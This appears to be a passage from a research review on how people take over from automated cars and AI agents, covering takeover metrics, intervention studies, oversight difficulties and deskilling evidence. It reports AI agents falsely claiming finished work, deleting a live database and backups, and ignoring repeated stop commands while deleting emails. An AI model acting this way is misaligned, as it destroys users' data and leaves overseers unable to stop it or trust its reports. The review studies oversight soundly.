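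Self-ratings are the most direct evidence of whether a takeover was comfortable, and comfort affects whether people keep using the automation. They are much weaker evidence of whether the takeover was safe.

### Good numbers from bad driving

The same action can score well on one measure and badly on another. A driver who brakes hard stays further from the obstacle, which improves her smallest time to collision but counts against her on peak braking. The 2026 review contrasts a study that treated a long time to collision as a sign of a good takeover with the objection that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. Abrupt braking is uncomfortable and can cause a crash if someone is following closely.

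Raw values also mix the driver's skill with the difficulty of the scene. In some of the manoeuvres that Happee and colleagues analysed, traffic blocked the lanes on both sides for the first 2 to 3 seconds, so the driver had to brake before changing lanes. They estimated that traffic increased peak braking by 4.88 m/s², while having been in an automated car increased it by 1.62 m/s². A driver who braked hard may have been out of the loop, or may have responded correctly to a harder scene.

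*Takeover Quality* (Doubek, Loosveld and colleagues, 2020) objects to Gold's conclusion that drivers with less time react worse. It argues that when time is short, hard braking or a sharp swerve may be the only way to avoid an accident, so it can be a sign of good driving.

Researchers often respond by combining several measures into a single score. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) lists three such attempts: the TOC rating, the Takeover Performance Score and the Takeover Performance Index. The 2026 review also calls for a composite, weighted to reflect the designer's goals or participants' preferences. A composite captures more than any single measure, but who counts as having driven well then depends partly on the weights. A score that includes both peak braking and peak combined acceleration, for example, would count nearly the same thing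 twice. A composite of raw values also still penalises drivers for difficult scenes.

### Scoring the response against the urgency

Louw and colleagues accounted for the difficulty of the situation by comparing each driver's response with how urgent the scene was when she responded. Software proposed the moment when each driver's real evasive action began, and a researcher checked each one by hand. The team then calculated the inverse time to collision at that moment and measured the driver's fastest movement of the pedal or wheel between then and the peak of her input. A driver who judges the situation well should move the controls faster when the danger is closer.

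*A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, Engström and Lodin, 2016) analysed recordings of 116 real crashes and 241 near-crashes and found that the rate at which drivers increased their braking depended strongly on the urgency of the situation. According to Louw and colleagues, most drivers in such recordings reacted within a second of the time to collision falling to about five seconds. *A farewell to brake reaction times* therefore treats braking as a fairly fast response to a visibly looming car, rather than a slow response to a "hazard onset" chosen by a researcher. A score based on this approach doesn't need a takeover request to start the clock, so it could also apply to silent failures.

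An invented example shows what the method changes. Two drivers each approach a stationary car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and respond only by braking. The minimum constant deceleration needed to stop in time is the driver's speed squared, divided by twice the distance to the stationary car.

| | Early driver | Late driver |
|---|---|---|
| Distance when she starts to brake | 150 m | 75 m |
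| Inverse time to collision | 30 ÷ 150 = 0.2 per second | 30 ÷ 75 = 0.4 per second |
| Least braking needed | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Her actual braking | 6 m/s² | 6.5 m/s² |

On peak braking alone, the two look nearly the same, and the early driver looks slightly better. Relative to what the scene required, however, the early driver braked twice as hard as she had to, while the late driver braked only about 8% harder than necessary. (Louw and colleagues used how fast the driver moved the controls, not the braking itself, but the logic is the same.)

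The late driver's response fits the situation better, but she is in far more danger because she started with 2.5 seconds left instead of 5. She was also past the level of about 0.3 per second at which every driver who crashed in Louw's experiment had begun to respond. Lateness and proportion therefore need separate scores. Louw and colleagues use takeover quality to mean only how a driver performs in relation to the situation, however critical it is, so a driver can take over well and still crash.

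Happee and colleagues ran into the same issue. Drivers who had been in an automated car steered harder than manual drivers, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for how much time was left when each driver first acted. The harder steering therefore came mostly from having less time. But these drivers had less time because of the automation, which made them act 0.64 seconds later on average. The adjusted figure is useful for judging how well people handle the situation they are in, while the unadjusted figure is better for judging how much harm being out of the loop does.

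The method has other limits. Louw and colleagues expected drivers who had seen less of the road to respond less consistently, but their measure of consistency indicated the opposite, and they suspect the measure did not suit the data. Inverse time to collision also accounts only for the vehicle ahead, so a driver could turn the wheel at exactly the right rate and still hit a truck in the next lane.

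### Scoring the driver against a planned path

Doubek and colleagues compared drivers with a computer solving the same problem. The drivers, 25 Porsche employees, watched a comedy series while a simulated car drove itself at 130 km/h on a two-lane motorway. Roadworks then blocked their lane, and the car issued a takeover request. Each driver took over six times, with a time budget of 5, 7 or 20 seconds and either light or medium traffic. In medium traffic, a car was approaching from behind in the left lane at 140 km/h, so changing lanes immediately was unsafe.

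The reference came from a trajectory planner, a program developed at Volkswagen that works out a path for a car. The researchers gave it the same road and traffic as the driver and had it plan over the same time budget. It searched many sequences of actions, including lane changes, swerves and emergency stops, and chose the one with the highest reward. The reward rose with progress along the road and distance from other objects, and fell with harsh acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) and large movements of the steering wheel. Doubek and colleagues then calculated the usual measures for the driver and the planner, to judge each driver by the difference.

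With 7 seconds and medium traffic, the planner braked at about 4 m/s², just enough to let the faster car pass, and then changed lanes. Some drivers hardly braked and moved over early, pulling out in front of the faster car, which had to make an emergency stop. They still did well on both traditional measures, because their peak braking was low and their smallest time to collision was long. The best braking in this scene was between the lightest and the hardest, so a score that rewards lighter braking would have ranked these drivers above the planner.

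Time to collision had a similar problem in the 20-second scenes. The planner changed lanes fairly late, so it came closer to the roadworks than most drivers did. With that much time, leaving a larger margin was a matter of preference and did not mean better driving.

Drivers differed most from the planner when time was short. Overall, they accelerated and braked much harder than it did, especially when they had 5 seconds to take over. In the 5-second scene with medium traffic, two drivers hit the roadworks and three crossed the edge of the road. With 20 seconds, drivers typically took about as long as the planner to change lanes. This partly answers Doubek's own objection to Gold. Urgent takeovers require some abrupt driving, but the planner got through the same scenes much more smoothly, so much of the drivers' abruptness was unnecessary.

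The comparison is somewhat unfair to the drivers, though. The planner had complete information from the moment of the request, while people needed about 0.9 seconds to look at the road and 2 seconds to touch the wheel. The difference between planner and driver therefore combines slow reactions with poor driving. Running the planner again from the moment the driver first acted would separate these effects. Several participants also said the simulator's motion felt unrealistic, so they may not have noticed how hard they were accelerating.

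The planner's path is also best only according to the planner's own reward. Volkswagen had set the reward's weights by studying how people drove manually, and Doubek and colleagues note that a greater weight on progress would have produced a more aggressive reference path. They do not claim that the paths are optimal in any wider sense.

In a master's thesis on the same experiment, *Quantifying Take-Over Quality*, Loosveld (2019) turned these differences into two scores. The safety score combines four measures: the smallest time to collision, the smallest distance to the lane boundary, the smallest distance to the overtaking car, and how hard that car had to brake. The comfort score combines measures of jerk and of how quickly the car moved sideways. For each measure, Loosveld put the difference between the driver and the planner on a common scale, then added up the weighted results. Both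 scores run from 0, which means the driver matched or beat the planner on every measure, to 1, which means a crash for safety and very uncomfortable driving for comfort.

Because safety is scored separately, a smooth ride can't make up for a near miss. Beating the planner earns nothing extra, so a driver also can't raise her score by leaving a huge margin. But the safety score is itself a weighted combination of four measures, so a driver who forces another car to brake hard could do well on the other three and still get a moderate score.

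Whether straying from a reference path counts as a fault depends on which path is used. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) measures how far drivers strayed from the path the automation had planned. It treats a larger distance as a larger contribution by the driver, and no distance as complete reliance on the automation. The study's hypothesis was that people who strayed further would feel more responsible for the driving. This measure shows how much the driver changed, but not whether the change was good. Distance from the best available path helps show that. The distinction matters just as much when a person takes over from an AI agent.

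## How do people take over from AI agents today?

A driver who gets a takeover request has to drive. Someone using an AI agent can usually tell the agent what to do differently instead of taking over, and most people do. As a result, takeovers in the strict sense are rare in the available records. Many that do happen are not recorded. A useful measure has to account for this behaviour.

### Stepping in while an agent browses the web

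CowCorpus, the dataset behind *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, records who was in control at each step. Twenty people each did 20 tasks with a browsing agent that they could pause, override and resume. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as comparing the mileage of two used cars, and each person chose the other ten. The 400 runs were short. On the shared tasks, a run lasted just under two minutes on average, with 7.1 steps taken by the agent and 1.6 by the person.

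The researchers describe each user with four measures:

- **Intervention frequency** is the number of interventions divided by the total number of steps, whoever took them.
- **Intervention intensity** is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
- **Handback rate** is the share of interventions that end in a handback.
- **Intervention position** is the average point in the run at which the human steps fall, where 1 is the end.

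For example, suppose the agent takes four steps, the person takes two, the agent takes three more, and the person finishes with one. There are two interventions in ten steps, so the frequency is 0.2. The person took three steps and the agent took seven, so the intensity is 3/7, or 0.43. The agent resumed after the first intervention but not the second, so the handback rate is 0.5. The person's steps were the fifth, sixth and tenth, which average to the seventh of ten, so the position is 0.7.

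The researchers used these measures to sort the 20 users into four styles.

| Style | How often they step in | When | What they do with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | – | Leave it with the agent |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier in the run | Nearly always give it back |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | Alternate with the agent |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Tend to keep it and finish the task |

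The name of the last style is a little misleading, because hands-on and collaborative users also take control. Takeover users stand out because they keep it. The researchers also set the number of groups at four in advance and studied only 20 people, an average of five per group, so other users might sort into different groups. The published totals are also inconsistent. The overall count of 1,476 human steps would mean that people took about a third of all steps, but the averages per task imply only about 500 human steps.

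None of the four measures records whether the task ended well. A low handback rate is especially ambiguous, which matters if handback is to serve as a sign of recovery. A user scores zero if she gives up on the agent and does the second half of the task herself, but also if she lets the agent do everything except the final click.

### Why people step in

CowCorpus users often stepped in to break the agent out of a loop or to correct a mistake, such as when it picked a location filter before it had finished searching for the product. Sometimes they intervened because they hadn't said what they wanted. Some thought to name a brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one. Others stepped in when the agent had made no mistake, to get past a captcha or to stop it before an irreversible step.

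*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% said they intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. These percentages are shares of developers, so they don't show how often each reason led to an intervention.

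In a driving experiment, everyone agrees that hitting the stationary car is a failure. But when a person takes over because an agent is buying the wrong toothpaste, the right result depends on what she wants, and she may have figured that out only while watching the agent.

This also makes it hard for an agent to know when to ask for help. The CowCorpus researchers trained models to predict the steps at which users would intervene. Always predicting "no intervention" was right for 85.3% of the test steps, because interventions are uncommon. The best trained model was equally accurate, although it did catch some interventions. An agent that used such predictions to decide when to ask got ratings 36.8% higher on average than the original agent, but 12 of its 16 raters had never used the original.

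### Correcting the agent instead of doing the work

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from public software projects. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done, and kept 16,118 of them. The conversation showed that the problem had been resolved in only 1,504 episodes (9.33%). In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, in 2.99% it corrected itself, and in 5.52%, or about 83 episodes, the developer took over. Dividing 83 by all 16,118 episodes would give a misleading 0.5%, because nobody knows how the other 14,614 ended.

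Even the figure of 83 is uncertain. Tang and colleagues counted a takeover only if the developer wrote in the chat that she had reverted, patched or finished the work herself. The log doesn't show corrections she made in her editor without mentioning them, so they expect that they undercounted. They cite an analysis by Baumann and colleagues, which found that only 44% of agent-written code survived into the versions of the project that developers finally saved. People or agents must have replaced the rest, but it is hard to tell which from a chat log. The language model that sorted the episodes also made mistakes. When experts checked who had resolved 34 of them, they agreed with the model on 88%, so its error rate of about 12% was larger than the share of takeovers it was estimating.

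Developers seem to take over more when doing so is easy. The share was 7.31% among those using an agent in a code editor, where the files are already open, and 3.02% among those using one from the command line. It was highest, at 13.33%, when the agent had done more than the developer asked. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining to the agent what to roll back.

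*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report by a team that used AI agents to develop an AI model, describes a similar pattern based on people's own accounts. The team collected records of 769 tasks from 56 participants and asked them to recall the most consequential difficulty in each. Of the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty and response, 76.0% moved forward with human help, agents recovered by themselves in 23.0%, and 1.0% stayed unresolved.

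| What the person did | Share of the 588 tasks |
|---|---|
| Added context or clarified the requirements | 35.2% |
| Diagnosed the problem or changed the method | 34.7% |
| Edited part of the work | 3.2% |
| Took over | 0.7% |

The last row is about four tasks. These figures come from one team's recollections, and each participant reported only one difficulty per task, so smaller manual fixes probably went unrecorded.

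The same records show that people did more by hand after the agent had produced its main output. That output needed substantial revision in 354 tasks. The agent made the changes after human feedback in 75.4% of these tasks, and a person edited the output directly in 19.2%. People on this team therefore seldom took over from a struggling agent but fairly often finished its output themselves. A test that measures only takeovers during a run would miss much of the work people do by hand.

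### What makes stepping in hard

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' company, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent work, but they glanced at its log or noticed when a run was taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers watched so little because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. In the terms used for drivers, the developers were out of the loop for most of the run.

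Correcting an agent partway through a run often failed. One developer said the agent did not get back on track even with the right context, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 37% of developers said they often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. A restart is neither steering nor a takeover, because the person doesn't correct the work in progress or continue it. Someone who restarts after five seconds has acted quickly but may have lost an hour of good work along with the error.

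People who do want to continue the work have to understand it first. One of the interviewed developers tried to make a very small change, such as a font size, and spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code because the agent had written it. Developers repeat part of this work each time they ask the agent for a fix, because they feel they have to review everything again in case the agent has also changed something else. Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 59% said it was very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and 58% said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents.

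A failure that the agent reports as a success is worse than a silent one, because the person gets a signal that everything is fine. In the same survey, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate reports of this kind in 22.58% of their episodes.

Requests for approval do not guarantee attention either. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a destructive command or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave their agents more independence tended to approve more actions without close review. A person may therefore approve an action quickly without knowing what she agreed to.

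It can also be risky to act while the agent is still working. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched developers use a coding agent. One developer edited the code alongside the agent, which then duplicated part of the fix, and the developer had to reject its changes. Another developer saw the agent taking the wrong approach but let it finish because she was afraid of breaking something. Her response time would have looked slow, although she had noticed the problem and decided to wait.

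### Does writing some of the code by hand help?

Kumar and colleagues also examined how the developers' ways of working related to their success. In early 2025, 19 Microsoft employees used the Cursor coding agent on 33 unresolved issues in open-source projects they had contributed to. The researchers counted an issue as solved if the developer was satisfied with the fix, even if some configuration or testing remained to be done after the session. The developers solved 16 of 29 issues, excluding four that they dropped for unrelated reasons.

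| | Solved when the developer did this | Solved when she did not |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote some code by hand | 11 of 14 (79%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Debugged or tested by hand | 10 of 19 (53%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

In the first row, developers who wrote code did better, but something else may explain the difference, because Kumar and colleagues did not assign anyone to write code or to leave it to the agent. In 10 of the 14 issues where developers wrote code, they only edited what the agent had suggested, possibly when it was already close to a solution. Developers who split an issue into parts and gave the agent one at a time solved 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue at once. Developers who wrote code by hand may therefore also have been more involved in other ways that helped.

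Selection could have the opposite effect for debugging. People tend to debug when something is broken, so they may do more manual debugging on harder issues, even if it helps solve them.

Chance is a less plausible explanation for the first row, where Fisher's exact test on the counts gives a p-value of about .03. But the test assumes that the issues are independent, and some developers contributed several. The researchers also compared many factors and deliberately ran no significance tests. They had told participants to try the agent for everything and make only small manual changes, so the study provides little evidence about people who take over completely. Controlled experiments can better show whether human work on an agent's output improves it.

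### When stepping in comes too late or fails

Most of the problems in these studies led only to lost time and frustration. Of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, 90.50% led only to wasted effort or lost trust for developers, and just 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. Public databases of AI incidents contain more serious cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies 695 incidents from two of these databases by how the interaction broke down and how independently the system was acting. A system had low autonomy if the user was involved in each of its actions, and high autonomy if it acted alone between points of human involvement.

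| What went wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The error was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the system or regain control, and failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| The people affected could not undo or repair the damage | 42 | 22 | 20 |

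An incident can appear in more than one row. In one case where nobody had a real chance to intervene, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. Drivers in experiments often get less time than that to take over, but they get an alarm.

Failed attempts to regain control show most clearly why timing only the first response is inadequate. A woman who works on AI alignment at Meta saw an agent start deleting her emails in bulk. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on. By the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. Timing only her first command would give a fast takeover, even though she had not yet regained control.

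Regaining control does not undo what has already happened. One agent, trying to clear a project's cache of temporary files, deleted an entire section of the user's drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Another removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing a booking system and could not restore the person's place. That person had no contact with the agent or its user, so a score based only on the user's files and records would leave out the harm.

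These counts do not show how common each kind of failure is, because they cover only publicly reported incidents. The researchers draw no conclusions from the differences in size between categories. They also checked 280 of the database entries their search had left out and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that about 230 are missing overall.

### How long agents work unattended

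CowCorpus runs lasted a minute or two, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents can now attempt much longer ones. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software. The time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

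The 27 hours are the time a skilled person would need for the task, not the time an agent spends running without supervision, which could be much shorter or longer. The model also fails half the time on tasks of that length. The figure depends on estimates of how long people take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

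In everyday work, agents need people's help on much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an OpenAI figure that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *Atria Dawn* cites another OpenAI finding, that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of how long a task agents can complete with data on real use inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

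But people are letting agents do more between instructions. Among 22 participants in the *Atria Dawn* project, agents took a median of 11.0 actions per prompt on 7 August 2026 and 28.5 on 4 September. Many of the researchers also switched off permission checks so long runs would not stall. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who often run several agent sessions at once. A person who steps in may therefore have to reconstruct dozens of actions they didn't see, possibly in more than one session, whereas the typical CowCorpus user had about seven.

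## What do experiments show about people who check or continue work done with AI?

Unlike records of everyday agent use, experiments control what each person sees or works with. So far, they have covered separate parts of a takeover: finding an agent's error, continuing work that someone else produced with AI, and doing a task once the AI is no longer available. Few measured both speed and correctness, and gains in one did not reliably come with gains in the other.

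### Finding an agent's errors

People have to notice a problem before they can fix it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. Magentic-UI displays a trace, a record of the agent's plan, actions and screenshots.

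In the first study, participants ran three set tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser or try again. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none reached the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering pizza, read in the trace that the cart held three items and believed it, although the browser showed two.

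In the second study, participants judged whether the answers from finished runs were right, using one of three kinds of summary of what the agent had done. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They also took longer with the checklist, about 525 seconds per answer compared with 390 for each of the others. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

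In a controlled third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the ordinary trace with a version that added the checklist and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants also rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g |
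|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Average time when the person caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Average confidence when the person missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results are spread. For example, people who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster on average with the new display, and the standard deviation of their times was about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 and correcting for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the ratio gives 0.65. The value is negative because people took less time with the new display. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the times follow a bell curve, a g of −0.65 means that about 74% of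 the times with the new display were faster than the average with the ordinary one.

These effect sizes are very uncertain because they come from only 12 people. The 95% confidence interval for the time to catch an error, which is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new display may have saved a lot of time or none.

Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the ordinary one. According to counts worked out from the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The difference came from the correct answers, of which they rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the new one. The new display seems to have helped people find errors sooner without helping them find more.

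The change in confidence is more worrying, because someone who is confident in a wrong answer has little reason to look again, let alone take over. People who missed an error were more confident with the new display, though the interval for this effect (0.01 to 1.88) only just excludes zero. One possible cause is that the checklist put a green tick beside every requirement marked as met in the agent's trace, even when it had not been met.

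Participants' accuracy with the two displays might have differed more in everyday use. They could browse the web freely, and many checked the answer by doing the task themselves, which several said they would not bother to do in ordinary life. They also only had to say whether an answer was right, and did not have to fix it.

### Continuing code that someone wrote with AI

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers extend code someone else wrote. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a recipe-finding web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. They produced 39 working solutions with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, new developers each received one of these solutions at random and added another feature to it without AI. Most of the participants were professionals.

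Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to finish, and those who inherited code written without AI took 173. The times varied so much that the 37-minute difference could easily be chance (p = .56), and its 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes saved to 38 minutes lost. A randomly chosen developer with AI-assisted code would have been faster than a randomly chosen developer from the other group only about 54% of the time.

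Borg and colleagues' experiment found no reliable difference, but it was too small to rule one out. They had aimed for 256 completed tasks across the two phases and got 151. With 75 people in the second phase, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations, but only a 17% chance of detecting one of 0.2. They also estimated the probability that developers worked faster on code by regular AI users, but the result depended heavily on their starting assumptions. It was 76% with neutral assumptions and below 40% with pessimistic ones. Many developers had taken breaks, and the researchers mostly replaced those developers' recorded times with the developers' own estimates.

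Borg and colleagues counted only solutions that passed a set of acceptance tests, so correctness could not vary much in this experiment. The time they report is the time to reach a working result, not the time to a first action, and it leaves out everyone who didn't reach one. Of the 225 people assigned to the second phase, 150 submitted no valid solution. Some of them probably never started, as happened in the first phase, but anyone who gave up because the inherited code was too confusing is also missing from the results.

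The quality of the final code hardly differed either. On CodeHealth, a scale from 1 to 10 that penalises code that is hard to understand, the group with AI-assisted code averaged 8.49 and the other group 8.44. However, in 55% of the solutions built on AI-assisted code, the new developer made an already complicated piece of code worse, compared with 31% of the others. Developers given AI-assisted code also simplified such code more often (20% against 9%).

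The experiment provides little evidence of how much extra effort continuing someone else's code requires, because everyone in the second phase inherited a stranger's code and there was no comparison group of developers continuing their own. It also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Most developers in the first phase used tools that complete code or answer questions, and they probably understood what they submitted better than people understand the output of a long agent run. The code worked when the next developer received it, while a person who takes over from a failing agent inherits something broken.

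### Doing the task after the assistant is gone

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In each, one group worked through a series of problems with a chat assistant in a sidebar, while a control group worked without it. The assistant had the solution to every problem, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had to solve the same three problems alone. People could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

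| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved fewer of the final problems in all three experiments, but the first experiment probably exaggerates the difference. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and someone in the AI group who was bad at fractions could pass that test by copying from the assistant. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group kept mostly people who could do fractions.

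The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the assistant appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, a small but statistically significant effect (0.20 standard deviations), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The evidence that the assistant made people worse at the problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them give up, which comes mainly from the reading experiment.

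A person who skips a problem responds almost at once, so she would seem quick if only response time were measured. Skipping doesn't explain the whole gap in solve rates between the two groups. In the second experiment, if a skipped problem counts as unsolved, the AI group solved about 79% of the problems it attempted and the control group about 83%.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. These two groups of AI users had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start, but they chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them could explain the result. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier randomised study with a similar result. High-school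 students who had practised maths with GPT-4 did worse without it later, and a tutor version designed to guide them reduced the harm.

### An experiment that found no harm

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, got a different result. In late 2025, they asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to read an email from a fictional boss, study several sources of information and write a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. About half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant. Everyone then answered follow-up questions without it, including one on the root cause of the problem and some on what they remembered.

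The assistant raised the scores of replies by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among those with more. Once it was gone, the people who had used it did no worse than those who had not. Among the less educated, those who had used it still scored 0.17 standard deviations higher. Among the more educated, they also scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

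The two sets of results are compatible because the studies tested people differently once the assistant was gone. Liu and colleagues set new problems, so people had to do the work themselves. Cruces and colleagues asked about the problem people had just worked on, and the assistant may already have told them the root cause. Remembering it would raise their scores even if they had learned nothing they could use on another problem. Cruces and colleagues describe the follow-up as a check on where the gains came from, not a general test of skill.

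Incentives differed too. People in the Argentine experiment could earn up to about US$18 in gift cards, depending on how well they did in the task and the follow-up, which gave them a reason to understand the assistant's work. Among those who used the assistant heavily, only people who also put sustained effort into the task scored substantially higher in the follow-up. Similarly, Liu's participants who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers.

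Someone who takes over from an agent has to know what has happened so far, which the Argentine follow-up measured, and then do the next steps herself, which the fraction problems measured. Doing well on the first would not guarantee doing well on the second. Both experiments lasted less than half an hour and tested people immediately, so they can't show what happens to skills over months of use.

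### Skills after months of using AI

The best evidence on longer use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous).

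In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI assistance in late 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the AI was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

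Doctors with an average of 27.6 years of experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI made the doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it. If so, the problem is closer to the passive monitoring that Endsley and Kiris described than to the slow loss of manual skill that Bainbridge feared.

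The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have hurried and found less, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The fall was also largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, so part of it could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but that does not rule out these other explanations.

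Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 22.4% of those without AI in the same months and 28.4% before the AI was introduced. Comparing only the two later figures would make the AI appear to improve detection, even though some or all of the difference could come from doctors doing worse when the AI was off. Measuring an agent's value against the unaided work of people who have come to rely on it has the same problem.

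Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill among 13 doctors in Norway who used AI and then gave it up. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in total before, during and after their use of AI, and skill was measured as the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group.

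The Norwegian trial is one of the few studies here with some data on both speed and success. Experienced and inexperienced doctors both spent longer inspecting the bowel while they used AI, but only the inexperienced ones found more polyps. The times are incomplete because they exclude many examinations in which the doctor removed or sampled tissue.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing could explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any harm may therefore fade once people stop using the AI. It would still be a concern for takeovers, because a person who takes over from an agent has usually been relying on it until that moment.

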